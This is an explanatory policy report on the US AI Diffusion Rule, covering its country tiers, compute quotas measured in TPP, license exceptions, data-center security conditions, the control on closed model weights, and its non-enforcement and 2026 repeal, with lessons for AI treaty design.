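# The US AI Diffusion Rule: country tiers, compute caps and what they suggest about exporter-set duties in an AI treaty

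## The rule and the legal powers behind it

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation that set how many advanced AI chips companies in almost every country could buy, and on what security terms. The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. A short list of close partners could keep buying almost freely, arms-embargoed destinations could buy almost nothing, and all other countries had quotas. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed it in November 2026.

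The chips at issue are the processors that train and run large AI models, typically thousands of them working together in a data center. Companies in the United States and a few allied countries lead in designing and making them. Gibson Dunn's legal briefing *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) identified that lead as the source of the rule's leverage, because anyone who wants the chips has to build AI within a system that the US and a few like-minded governments can monitor. Anyone drafting a treaty on AI computing power would have to settle many of the questions BIS tried to settle alone, starting with which states to trust with large clusters of chips and what to ask of them in return.

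### How a license requirement binds a foreign buyer

The rule's legal authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS writes the Export Administration Regulations. According to the agency's press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), these regulations cover goods, software and technology of US origin, certain items produced in foreign factories, and some activities of US persons. They apply to exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country that change the user or the use. A chip lawfully exported to Kuala Lumpur therefore remains under US jurisdiction when its owner wants to sell it to another firm in the city.

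Each controlled item has a classification number, and for each number the regulations list the destinations that require a license. The seller applies to BIS, which decides, and the regulations indicate in advance how it is likely to rule. Under a presumption of approval, BIS is expected to grant the license unless officials find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, BIS is expected to refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. Case-by-case review has no presumption either way.

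For advanced chips, the presumption of denial applies to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed destinations, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also applies to companies located elsewhere if their ultimate parent is in one of these destinations, so BIS treats a sale to a Singapore firm with an ultimate parent in China much as it would treat a sale to China.

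The country quotas worked the same way. BIS would review sellers' license applications with a presumption of approval until the chips it had licensed to a country reached that country's allocation, and would then switch to a policy of denial. The quota placed no legal obligation on anyone in the buying country. BIS can also change its review policy without seeking approval from anyone abroad. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) shifted some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

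A license exception is a standing permission to export without applying for a license, provided the parties meet stated conditions. These conditions turn a duty on an American seller into a duty on a foreign buyer. For example, the small-order exception in the regulatory text (BIS, 2025) allowed any one buyer outside the embargoed group to receive a modest amount of computing power each year without a license. Before the first shipment, the buyer had to sign a statement that it would not pass the chips to any user or use that the regulations prohibit, and that it had not already used up its allowance for the year. The exporter then had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. The buyer had never dealt with the US government and may have had no presence in the country, but it signed because the seller could not ship otherwise.

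This power has a limit that shaped the rule. The statute covers items, and renting out a chip's computing power over the internet does not obviously move an item. BIS had long advised that providers of computing capacity fall outside the regulations because they ship nothing to their customers. In January 2025 the agency worked around the gap by attaching conditions to the hardware. To use the exception for close partners, a buyer had to agree not to rent the chips to outsiders for training the most powerful controlled models unless BIS authorized it. The repealing rule of November 2026 addresses remote access more directly, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as an apparent expansion of BIS's claimed authority. The agency had earlier pressed Congress to pass a bill on this point, which suggests that it once doubted that the statute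 covered remote access.

### Chips and models from outside the United States

Many advanced chips never enter the United States. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with US technology or equipment.

The US claims jurisdiction over foreign-made chips based on how they were made and where they are going. A chip meets the first test if it is the "direct product" of listed US software or technology, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product or has a "major component" that is. One essential machine made with listed US technology can therefore bring a Taiwanese production line's advanced chips under US law. The second test covered only particular groups of destinations until January 2025, when BIS extended it to any location worldwide. Gibson Dunn points out that most advanced chips depend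 at some point on American software, technology or tools, so very few fall outside the claim.

BIS then extended the idea to model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone holding them can use to run the model. The rule controlled the weights of models trained with 10^26 computational operations or more, unless the developer had published them or the model was less capable than the best published one. For weights produced abroad, BIS treated the controlled chips as the "plant" and the weights as the plant's product. For example, a laboratory in Brazil that trained such a model on chips made in Taiwan with American tools would have needed a US license to send its own model out of Brazil.

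Gibson Dunn called the scope of this second claim "breathtaking" and doubted that BIS could enforce it, since it was unclear how foreign developers would learn that Washington claimed jurisdiction over their models, or whether they would submit to it. The doubt seems justified, because only a few firms can make advanced chips and the United States can threaten to cut them off from things they need, but there is no such bottleneck for model weights once somebody has copied them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights and its foreign direct product rule but left the worldwide claim over chips in place.

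### Counting computing power

Quotas need a unit that adds up across chips of different makes and generations. BIS used total processing performance (TPP), which it defines in the technical notes to the chips' entry on the control list. In simplified form:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers involved

Nvidia's H100, the data-center chip that commentators use as a yardstick, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The score is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip processes them about twice as fast but they are half as long.

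Dividing a TPP figure by 15,800 converts it to H100 equivalents. The rule's basic country quota of 790,000,000 TPP equals 50,000 chips, which matches the estimate in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The yearly allowance for small orders, 26,900,000 TPP, equals about 1,700 chips, the number in Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

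TPP measures only a chip's peak arithmetic performance. It does not account for memory bandwidth, although a chip that has to wait for data from memory will not reach that peak. Because the quotas were set in TPP, a country that bought newer, faster chips would have used up its share with fewer of them.

### From China to the whole world

The worldwide license requirement was the third in a series of BIS chip controls. On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making them, saying it aimed to slow China's military modernization and surveillance. A year later, BIS (2023) widened the chip controls from China and Macau to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover countries listed on national-security grounds, on missile-technology grounds, and because of arms embargoes. It exempted countries that also appear on certain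 lists of partners. Applications for most of the newly covered destinations got a presumption of approval, and the purpose there was mainly to make sellers ask first. But BIS found that Chinese companies were still buying the chips through foreign subsidiaries in places without controls. The January 2025 rule closed that route by requiring a license for every destination. BIS then had to write exceptions and quotas to let ordinary trade through, and these make up most of the rule.

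BIS issued all three as interim final rules, meaning that it made binding regulations and took comments afterward. When commenters on the 2022 controls objected to this, BIS replied that the Export Control Reform Act permits controls without a prior proposal, and that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. It also said that it shared concerns about unilateral controls that put American companies at a disadvantage. BIS allowed more time with the 2025 rule, giving companies 120 days before they had to comply and citing the statute's requirement that rules be "transparent, predictable, and timely". Foreign governments and buyers could object during those months, but they had no part in the drafting. The docket in the official record, BIS (2025), shows 67 comments.

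### What happened when

It is not quite right to say, as news reports often do, that the rule "was to take effect" in May 2025 or that the Trump administration "rescinded" it that month.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 13, 2025 | BIS announces the rule, effective the same day |
| January 15, 2025 | The Federal Register publishes the text |
| May 13, 2025 | BIS announces a future repeal and says it will not enforce the rule in the meantime |
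| May 15, 2025 | Original deadline for companies to comply |
| January 15, 2026 | Original deadline for some of the data-center security requirements |
| November 19, 2026 | The repeal takes effect |

The confusion began with the May announcement. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* records that BIS promised a formal notice of repeal and a replacement "in the future", and said it would tell its officials not to enforce the rule until then. The Associated Press story that ran as ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* treated the rule as already repealed. But a press release cannot repeal a regulation, and the notice did not come for eighteen months. Companies had to decide for themselves how to treat a rule that was still law but that the government had said it would not enforce. In November 2025,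 according to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release itself counted as a rule. The repeal finally came in the November 2026 rule on remote access, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) dates to November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this rule also restored the license requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so in that respect the countries covered are roughly the same as in 2023, with some additions.

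In the repealing rule, BIS stated that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The exceptions and authorizations were available from the start, though, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), so that companies able to move quickly could use them. The restrictions never operated and no country was subject to a cap, so there is no record of whether buyers who reach one wait, bargain with Washington, or order from a Chinese supplier. Claims about the effects of the caps, from admirers and critics alike, rest on forecasts, public comments, government and company reactions to the announcement, and later events that resemble the rule in some way. These sources are evidence, but several of those who supplied it had chips to sell or wanted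 to buy them.

### Duties that come with the goods

The signed statement for small orders is a simple example of a supplier-imposed duty, meaning an obligation that a buyer or its government did not negotiate but must accept as a condition of supply. A state that joins a treaty has usually had some say in the wording, consents to its duties, and can hold the other parties to theirs. A buyer under a supplier-imposed duty, by contrast, can only accept the supplier's terms or go without, and the supplier can change those terms whenever its own law allows.

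The rule let a government roughly double its country's quota by giving Washington certain assurances, which would have involved talks between states. But BIS had fixed the size of the increase beforehand and kept the right to review quotas for later years.

A case in June 2026 showed how quickly a supplier can withdraw access, though it concerned AI models rather than chips. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, anywhere. Anthropic had no quick way to tell its foreign users from its domestic ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. Companies and public bodies in countries allied to the United States lost access without notice, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

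## How countries were sorted and how much computing power each could buy

BIS listed the first-tier countries in a supplement to the export regulations. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. The others were the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The third tier consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed destinations in Country Group D:5. Every other country was in the second tier.

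The law firm Covington counted 23 countries in group D:5 in January 2025. Besides Russia and Belarus, they were China, North Korea, Burma, Cambodia and Afghanistan in Asia; Iran, Iraq, Syria and Lebanon in the Middle East; Cuba, Haiti, Venezuela and Nicaragua in the Americas; and Libya, Sudan, South Sudan, Eritrea, Somalia, Zimbabwe, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of Congo in Africa. Gibson Dunn's list from the same month includes Cyprus and leaves out Nicaragua. The difference matters for Cyprus, an EU member, which would have had a quota under Covington's list but faced a presumption of denial under Gibson Dunn's. BIS had not drawn up group D:5 with AI in mind, so a decision about weapons sales could also change a country's access to chips.

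Third-tier countries could still buy some chips. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the aim was to stop these countries from training advanced AI systems while letting them buy chips for general purposes such as telecommunications and banking. An existing exception let sellers ship some powerful chips there after giving BIS 25 days' notice, provided the makers had not designed or marketed the chips for data centers.

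The middle tier probably included more than the roughly 120 countries commentators usually cite, since subtracting the other two tiers from the 193 members of the United Nations leaves slightly more than 150. It included Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, Singapore, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the first tier. Gibson Dunn noted that the middle tier was an odd mixture of close US allies and countries that US licensing officials usually regard as evasion risks.

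### The reasons for the list

The rule's preamble, quoted by Gibson Dunn, gave two reasons for choosing these 18 destinations. Their governments had "implemented measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies" and had created "ecosystems" in which firms would use advanced AI to further security and foreign policy interests shared with the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) summarizes the second reason differently, as an environment that encourages firms to get the most economic benefit from AI.

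An outsider could in principle check the first reason by looking at a country's export control law and how well its government enforces it. The second is a judgment about how a country's companies will behave and whose interests they will serve. Gibson Dunn concluded that the middle-tier countries were alike in that Washington believed they had not yet adopted controls on chips and computing power like its own. *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a critical article in The Diplomat, described the 18 as allies that had explicitly aligned themselves with US policy toward China. The two readings are similar, since the main purpose of the controls is to keep chips from China. The list also includes Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make many of the advanced chips, memory and manufacturing machines that the industry needs, so Washington could hardly run a worldwide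 chip control without them.

BIS did not turn either reason into a test. The supplement only lists names, and the regulation sets no standard that a government could meet to join the list, no procedure for applying, and no schedule for reviewing who belongs. BIS did write procedures for almost everyone else. A data-center operator could apply for trusted status, and an AI developer could ask BIS to confirm that the controls did not cover its model. Under a companion rule, as Covington explains, a chip designer could apply to join a list of approved designers. But Poland or India could not tell from the regulation what law to pass to reach the first tier, and would have had to persuade BIS to amend the list.

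The only step up that BIS did define for governments was much smaller. A second paragraph in the same supplement was meant to list countries that had given the US government assurances. Those countries could get a larger quota but would have stayed in the middle tier. BIS published the paragraph's heading with no countries under it.

### Small orders

The simplest route for a middle-tier buyer was the small-order exception, officially License Exception Low Processing Performance, which allowed 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster, the exception was meant to give buyers access to amounts of computing power too small to raise national security concerns.

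BIS tried to stop companies from splitting a large order into small ones. It defined the buyer as the ultimate parent that owns the chips, so a group with ten subsidiaries had one allowance. The limit covered shipments from all sellers together. Sellers had to ship directly to that buyer, which prevented a local distributor from importing a stock of chips and reselling them. They also had to notify BIS before a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, and the buyer had to notify BIS when its allowance ran out. The ownership definition leaves unclear whether public universities and hospitals must share one allowance in the many countries where the state ultimately owns them.

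Any number of buyers in one country could use the exception, and Covington confirms that their purchases did not count toward the country's quota. Thirty unrelated buyers taking their full allowance in a single year would have received about 51,000 H100s, slightly more than the country's basic three-year quota. But those chips would have been spread across thirty separate places, and BIS was mainly worried about large clusters.

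### Licenses and the country allocation

A buyer that wanted more than the small-order allowance could ask its seller to apply for an individual license. Chips exported under these licenses counted toward the country's allocation of 790 million TPP, or 50,000 H100s. The allocation was a single total for 2025 through 2027, and chips exported before 2025 did not count toward it.

Every middle-tier country got the same cap of 50,000 H100s. That is one chip for every 28,000 people in India, which has a population of about 1.4 billion, and one for every eight people in Iceland. A flat cap is easy to write and administer, and officials have no reason to argue over how much each country needs. But it does not depend on a country's population or economy, or on the risk that its companies will pass chips on.

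BIS called the allocation an "installed base", meaning chips in place, but to track it, BIS added up what it had licensed. Several rules made it harder for a company to reserve quota it did not intend to use. The seller had to submit a purchase order or contract with the application, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity on it. The license would usually be valid for one year instead of the normal four. The paragraph on country allocations does not provide for returning TPP to the country if chips fail or a licensed sale falls through. By contrast, BIS expressly let approved data-center operators exclude from their count any chips that had failed or that they had lost or sold.

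For the years after 2027, BIS planned to review the allocations annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. BIS said that three years of figures would give industry some predictability, but that security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were changing too much to set figures further ahead. A company planning a data center to run well beyond 2027 would therefore have known its country's quota for only the first part of the center's working life.

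If a government gave assurances about protecting chips, the increase could raise its country's allocation to as much as 1.58 billion TPP, or about 100,000 H100s. The increase was discretionary. According to Covington, US officials first had to decide that the government's commitments were appropriate, and BIS would then add the country to the empty paragraph. Even the full increase would have been small compared with what a single approved company could get.

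### Approved data-center operators

A validated end user is a data-center operator that BIS approves in advance to receive chips without individual licenses. The rule split this status into national and universal versions. Both came with security and reporting duties, and chips received under either version did not count against the country allocation.

National status allowed a company to build in one country, with a separate authorization for each further country. The limit rose over time:

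| Period | Limit per company in each country (TPP) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 949.5 million | 60,000 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.266 billion | 80,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.5825 billion | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.899 billion | 120,000 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.69025 billion | 170,000 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.4815 billion | 220,000 |
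| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4.27275 billion | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

Every TPP figure in the schedule is an exact multiple of 15,825, so BIS evidently chose round numbers of H100s and converted them to TPP at that rate. Gibson Dunn reports that BIS set the limits about 12 months or one generation behind the cluster size it thought developers would need for the most advanced models. An approved company could therefore run a very large data center but should not have been able to assemble a cluster at the frontier.

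The country allocation was small by comparison. From the second quarter of 2026, one company's limit would have grown every three months by about as much as a country's basic quota for three years. Several such companies could also have operated in the same country, each with its own limit. A middle-tier country with three of them could have had 960,000 H100 equivalents in 2027 without using any of its quota.

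The status was hard to get because applicants faced an intensive review by several US agencies, and BIS could add requirements depending on the country. The regulation is not entirely clear on how far a company's eligibility also depended on its government. Under one provision, Washington "may" seek assurances from the host government before granting national status. Under another, an operator from the middle tier is eligible only if its government has an arrangement with the United States, and BIS may revoke the status if either side ends that arrangement. A well-run company could therefore have been ineligible because the two governments disagreed.

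### Why universal status suited large American cloud companies

Universal status was open only to companies with headquarters in the first tier. After one approval, such a company could build data centers anywhere outside the third tier, giving BIS 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site. Its limits were shares of its own computing power, counting the chips that its parents and subsidiaries owned. Section 748.15 of the regulations refers to these limits, and a supplement sets them out:

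- The company could place no more than 25 percent of its total outside the first tier.
- It could place no more than 7 percent in any single country outside the first tier.
- A company with headquarters in the United States could place no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

Gibson Dunn found no precedent in the export regulations for a requirement about where a company keeps its computing power. It compared the idea to the Commerce Department's efforts to bring chip factories to the United States. The research firm Rhodium Group likewise inferred in *Silent Saboteurs* that one of the rule's aims was to concentrate the deployment of computing power. The limits reward a company for building at home by letting it put one chip elsewhere for every three it has in the first tier.

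Because the limits are shares of a company's total computing power, they allow the most chips to companies that already own many. An American cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s could put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, which is more than Malaysia's basic quota, and 250,000 across the middle tier, as long as at least 500,000 stayed in the United States. For a young French company with 20,000, the same 7 percent limit would allow 1,400, fewer than any buyer could get each year through the small-order exception. Morrison Foerster estimated that 7 percent would probably amount to hundreds of thousands of chips, which implies an owner with about three million or more. The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are American.

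Covington reads national status as open to first-tier companies too, which fits the regulation's wording, although Morrison Foerster describes it as being for companies not eligible for universal status. On Covington's reading, any first-tier company with fewer than about 4.6 million H100 equivalents could have placed more chips in a single country by 2027 through national status than through universal status, because the national cap was 320,000 and the universal cap was 7 percent of the company's total.

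The terms of universal status made up for this. BIS planned to decide complete applications within 30 days where appropriate, and committed not to demand anything beyond the published guidelines. It made neither promise to applicants for national status. A company with universal status could move into a new country by giving notice, while a competitor from the middle tier had to apply again and perhaps wait for another government arrangement. A limit of 7 percent also allows more computing power as chips improve and the company's fleet grows, unlike a fixed quota in TPP.

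Among companies with universal status, only American ones had to keep half of their total computing power in their home country. A Japanese company with that status had to keep 75 percent within the first tier but could spread it among those countries as it liked. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the rule as a sweeping intervention that governed where companies deployed chips as well as who could import them and how many.

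### Why headquarters mattered as well as location

BIS had found Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, so a rule based on location alone would have been easy to evade. BIS therefore also considered where the buyer and any ultimate parent were headquartered. Three companies in the same building in Malaysia could have had very different access to chips. BIS would normally refuse to license chips to a company with a Chinese parent. A Malaysian company could buy within Malaysia's quota or seek national status. An American company could use universal status, if it had it, or apply for a license with a presumption of approval.

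The same test applied inside the first tier. The exception for close partners had no limit on quantity, and the seller had to send BIS the buyer's one-time certification only once the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. But the buyer had to be located and headquartered in the first tier, and so did any ultimate parent. An Emirati company with a data center in Frankfurt could not use the exception. Its seller would have needed a license, which Covington expected BIS to approve. If an Emirati group bought a Dutch cloud company, the Dutch company would have lost the exception for its next order.

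The location of a company's headquarters also determined whether it could hold controlled model weights outside the United States. An American company could store them at a secure site in Malaysia without a license, but a Malaysian company would need one, and BIS would review its application with a presumption of denial.

The license policy was less clear for a first-tier company that lacked approved status and was buying in a middle-tier country. One paragraph of the regulation gave a presumption of approval to any company with first-tier headquarters. The next applied the country allocation to shipments to any middle-tier destination. Both paragraphs cover an American company's purchase in Malaysia. According to Covington's summary, the company would get the presumption of approval, and the allocation would limit only middle-tier companies. But BIS wrote in its public guidance that whatever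 it licensed to a company without approved status would count against the host country's allocation. If both are right, an American company could have used up Malaysia's allocation and kept buying after BIS had started refusing Malaysian companies.

### Routes and limits compared

Another exception kept the worldwide license requirement from interrupting chip manufacturing. It let private companies outside the third tier, except those controlled by a non-US government, receive chips to develop, produce or store them before sale. A factory in Mexico that builds servers, for example, could import the chips that go into them without a license and in any quantity. It could not use the chips to train AI models, and it had to update its records of chips entering and leaving at least every six months. The factory's imports would not have counted toward the quota, because BIS counted only licensed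 chips.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit | H100 equivalents | Uses up the country allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for close partners | Buyers with both location and headquarters in the first tier | None | No limit | Not applicable |
| Small-order exception | Buyers outside the third tier | 26.9 million TPP a year for each ultimate owner | 1,700 a year | No |
| Manufacturing exception | Private companies that develop, make or store chips outside the third tier | None, but no AI training | No limit | No |
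| Individual license | Middle-tier buyers | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Individual license after government assurances | Buyers in countries that BIS adds to its list | Up to 1.58 billion TPP per country | Up to 100,000 | Yes |
| National validated end user | Approved operators from the first or middle tier | 633 million TPP, rising to 5.064 billion, per company in each country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
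| Universal validated end user | Approved operators with first-tier headquarters | 25 percent of the company's total outside the first tier and 7 percent in any one country there; American companies keep half at home | Depends on the company's total | No |

All of these figures exclude buyers with a parent in the third tier.

### One country with three buyers

Suppose three Chilean organizations wanted H100 chips in the second quarter of 2025, when Chile was in the middle tier and had given no assurances. A private university wanted 1,500, a telecommunications company 12,000, and a data-center operator 60,000.

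| Buyer | Order in TPP | Route | Counts against Chile's 790 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 1,500 × 15,800 = 23.7 million | Small-order exception | 0 |
| Telecommunications company | 12,000 × 15,800 = 189.6 million | Individual license | 189.6 million |
| Data-center operator | 60,000 × 15,800 = 948 million | National validated end user | 0 |

The university stays below 26.9 million TPP, so it needs no license and can place a similar order the following January. The telecommunications company uses 24 percent of Chile's allocation, leaving 600.4 million TPP, or 38,000 H100s, for everyone else who needs a license before 2028. The data-center operator has national status, and its order is just under that quarter's limit of 949.5 million TPP. Chile receives 73,500 new H100s in total, which is more than its cap of 50,000, because only the telecommunications company's 12,000 count toward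 the cap.

Without national status, the operator's order would exceed Chile's allocation even if nobody else had bought any chips. BIS could license the 38,000 chips left in the allocation and would refuse the other 22,000 in the order. If Chile gave its assurances and BIS granted the full increase, the allocation would rise to 1.58 billion TPP. The operator could then buy all 60,000 chips under license, leaving 442.4 million TPP, or 28,000 H100s, for other buyers.

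The "country cap" limited only purchases above the small-order allowance by companies that BIS had not vetted, so a country's total computing power could exceed it. Large operators had a strong reason to accept vetting and leave the quota to others.

The order of applications would have mattered too. If the operator had applied first, asking for 50,000 chips under an ordinary license, BIS could have approved them and then refused the telecommunications company until BIS set a new allocation. The regulation gave the Chilean government no way to reserve part of the quota for a hospital network or a national research center, or to decide which of its companies came first.

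## What the rule required of data centers, companies and governments

To buy chips outside the country quota, a data-center operator had to meet the conditions in supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the export regulations, which has 19 numbered paragraphs. The conditions applied to both kinds of validated end user, so a US cloud company and a Chilean operator faced much the same list, although BIS could add to it for the Chilean company. The owner of the chips applied for authorization, and if a different company operated them, that company needed its own. BIS could also ask for written assurances from others involved, such as the building's owner or its security firm.

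### Owners, investors and suppliers

An applicant had to show that nobody in a third-tier country could influence it. BIS took this test for "foreign ownership, control, or influence" from the manual for US defense contractors. BIS also planned to weigh the company's finances, the backgrounds of its managers and owners, any record of unauthorized technology transfers, and relevant security agreements between governments, over which a company has little control.

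The conditions also covered the applicant's investments. US rules restrict Americans from investing in certain Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum computing or AI. Under paragraph 3, a validated operator and its parents and subsidiaries had to follow those rules as if they were American. A sovereign wealth fund that owned an operator would therefore have had to apply the US rules to its own Chinese investments.

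Operators had to report shareholders and lenders from the third tier as well. Listed companies could leave out stakes below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. In a company worth $10 billion, 1 percent is $100 million, so the $1 million limit applies and the operator would have to report a Chinese fund with $2 million of its shares.

The operator also had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from third-tier companies, or on anything the US telecommunications regulator lists as a security risk. That list includes Huawei, which supplies mobile networks in much of the middle tier. The paragraph setting this requirement does not define dependence, so a telephone company with Huawei equipment in its network could not have known how much of that equipment to replace before applying.

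### FedRAMP High and the requirements with a later deadline

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the US government's process for approving the commercial cloud services its agencies use. Its levels depend on how much harm a breach would do. The High level is for unclassified data whose loss could have severe or catastrophic effects, such as law enforcement or emergency-service records. A provider at this level implements roughly 400 safeguards from NIST 800-53, a catalog published by the US standards agency. These safeguards cover areas such as who can log in, what activity the system records, and how the provider recovers from an attack. An independent assessor tests the safeguards, and a government agency then decides whether to accept the service.

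A foreign operator did not need a US agency as a customer, but under paragraph 14 its data centers had to comply with NIST 800-53 in a way consistent with FedRAMP High, and with nine additional named controls. These included practical exercises for staff, attempts by testers to break into the building, and guards on duty at all times. An assessor had to certify compliance every year. BIS accepted only assessors that the FedRAMP office recognized and that had already certified a provider at the High level, so a certificate from Chile's cybersecurity authorities, for example, would not have been enough.

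Paragraph 14 also set physical requirements, partly by reference to a US military construction standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The server area could have no windows. The site needed either a 24-hour roving guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to install hardware and software to detect tampering, and to have procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips". The text does not identify who might seize them. The host government is an obvious possibility, but a company operating there cannot lawfully resist a valid court order.

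Paragraph 15 dealt with AI models. Operators had to follow US government guidance on deploying AI securely, keep logs of how customers used the systems, and store controlled model weights on devices that held no other organization's data. They also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface with access to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow set of functions, such as returning the model's answers. For a model whose weights fill one terabyte, the dividing line is:

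1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds in six months ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

A busy chatbot service sends out more than that, so its operator would have had to ensure that users could get answers but not pieces of the weights. This safeguard is practical because the weights are a very large file, and a slow connection gives the operator time to notice a theft.

Paragraph 18 required operators to screen people with unescorted access to the data center and to run a program to detect insider threats. They had to exclude anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in the third tier, and look more closely at anyone who had worked for a third-tier company. Read literally, this excluded a Lebanese technician who had once worked for a ministry in Beirut.

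Operators had until January 15, 2026, to comply with these three paragraphs, eight months longer than they had for the rest. BIS probably allowed the extra time because operators might have to rebuild server rooms and hire assessors. The three paragraphs also applied outside the validated end-user program. A company from a first-tier country that wanted to store controlled weights in a middle-tier country without a license had to use a facility that met them.

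### Shipping, permitted uses and inspection

The operator was responsible for the chips from shipment to disposal. It had to agree on a shipping plan with the supplier, check the chips on arrival, and report theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. At the end of a chip's life, the operator had to dispose of it in a verifiable way.

Approved operators also needed BIS's permission to train a controlled model in a middle-tier country, or to rent out chips anywhere for a company headquartered outside the first tier to train one. Without that permission, they could still run finished models for customers, and could fine-tune a controlled model (adjust it with further training) if this took no more than 25 percent of the original training operations. An approved operator in Chile could have had hundreds of thousands of chips by 2027 and still needed BIS's permission to train a closed frontier model.

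Operators had to make sure nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other repression. They also could not serve any military or intelligence body if BIS told them the body could pose an unacceptable risk to US security or enable human rights abuses. This ban was not limited to the third tier, so BIS could have told a company to turn away its own country's intelligence service.

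Two provisions required operators to report every six months. One report, due in January and July, covered the chips received and, for national operators, listed current customers. The other, due in February and August, counted chips by facility for the operator and all its parents and subsidiaries. The second provision's wording on installed chips seems to contain a drafting mistake. It excludes every country outside the first tier, which would leave out the places BIS most wanted to know about. The next clause largely fixes this by requiring a breakdown of computing power everywhere outside the third tier.

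Operators had to keep records for five years, let BIS inspect them on site, and cooperate with audits of their facilities. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would prove that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the chips and a secure server nearby. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometers from the server.

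BIS had created a simpler version of the program in October 2024, which it describes as an extension of an older scheme for trusted buyers, with additional requirements for data centers. That version had a single kind of approval, which BIS later split into national and universal status. Most countries did not then need a license for these chips, so the program was a convenience for operators in the countries that did. In January 2025 BIS added the 19 paragraphs and the limits on quantity and location. The worldwide license requirement then made approval the main way to build a large data center in the middle tier.

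### The control on closed model weights

The control on weights applied only to closed models, those whose developers have not published the weights. Fine-tuning counted toward the threshold of 10^26 training operations, but collecting and preparing data did not. BIS considered computing power a reasonable proxy for what a model can do. Developers also fix their computing budget before they start training, so they would know in advance whether the control applied. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and promised to consider them.

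The threshold could also rise without a new regulation. A note in the control list exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one. In effect:

threshold = the larger of 10^26 and the operations needed to match the best published model

If matching the best published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt from the control. The US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy were to make the comparison using common benchmarks, and a developer could classify its own model or ask BIS to do so. Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise the threshold through amendments, but this note would have raised it automatically to some extent.

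A weakness of the note, as BIS describes it, is that it does not specify whose training methods determine the number of operations "needed". A developer with better methods needs fewer. The note also makes no distinction by nationality, so if a Chinese laboratory published a very capable model, American companies could export less capable closed models without a license. This is consistent with BIS's reasoning, since there is no need to steal a closed model when a more capable one is freely available.

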